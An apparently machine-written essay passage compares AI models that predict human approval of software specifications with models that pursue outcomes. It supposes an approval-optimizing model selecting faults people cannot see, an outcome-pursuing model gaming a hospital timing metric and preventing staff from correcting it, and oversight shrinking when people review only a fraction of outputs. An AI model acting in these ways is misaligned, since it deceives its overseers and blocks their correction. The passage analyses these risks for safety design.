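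People approve faulty software specifications. About 90% of the participants who saw the faulty condition for common elements missed the mistake, and 92% accepted the correct one. A perfect predictor of approval would therefore rate the two conditions almost equally. If a model generated a thousand specifications and showed people only the one with the highest predicted approval, it would tend to select faults that people can't see. This could happen without any intention to deceive, and it is the worry Kumar and Garrabrant raise about the transit system.

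A better target for the model to predict is what people would approve *after* seeing the consequences. Airbus's engineers accepted the condition on the shock absorbers, and the Main Commission questioned it only after the crash at Warsaw. To predict that later judgment, a model would need detailed knowledge of the world, including how pilots fly in bad weather, so it would no longer be a domain-confined prover. It still wouldn't have to pursue any goal, because it could describe the landing in which the reversers stay locked and leave the decision to the engineers.

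The argument for pursuing outcomes is that somebody has to find things out. A model that predicts approval may stop once it has correctly predicted that the nurse at the first desk will say yes, while one that aims to get patients treated has a reason to ask at the second desk, and to ask again a year later. People can write rules for some of this, such as "question the staff at every desk", but they have to know in advance which rules they will need.

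A model with such an aim also has a reason to influence whatever people use to measure success. If the hospital measures the time from registration to treatment, the model can improve the figure with a specification that delays registration. Correcting this would worsen the figure, so the model has a reason to prevent the staff from doing so. People can read a bad specification before the program runs, but they have no comparable way to read a model's aims.

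Choosing a specification seems to require forecasting what will happen and asking the people involved some questions, but not a model that acts to bring about an outcome. This holds as long as someone reads the forecasts and decides. If a model writes 10,000 specifications and people read 500, the model's prediction of what they would approve is also the final decision for the other 9,500.
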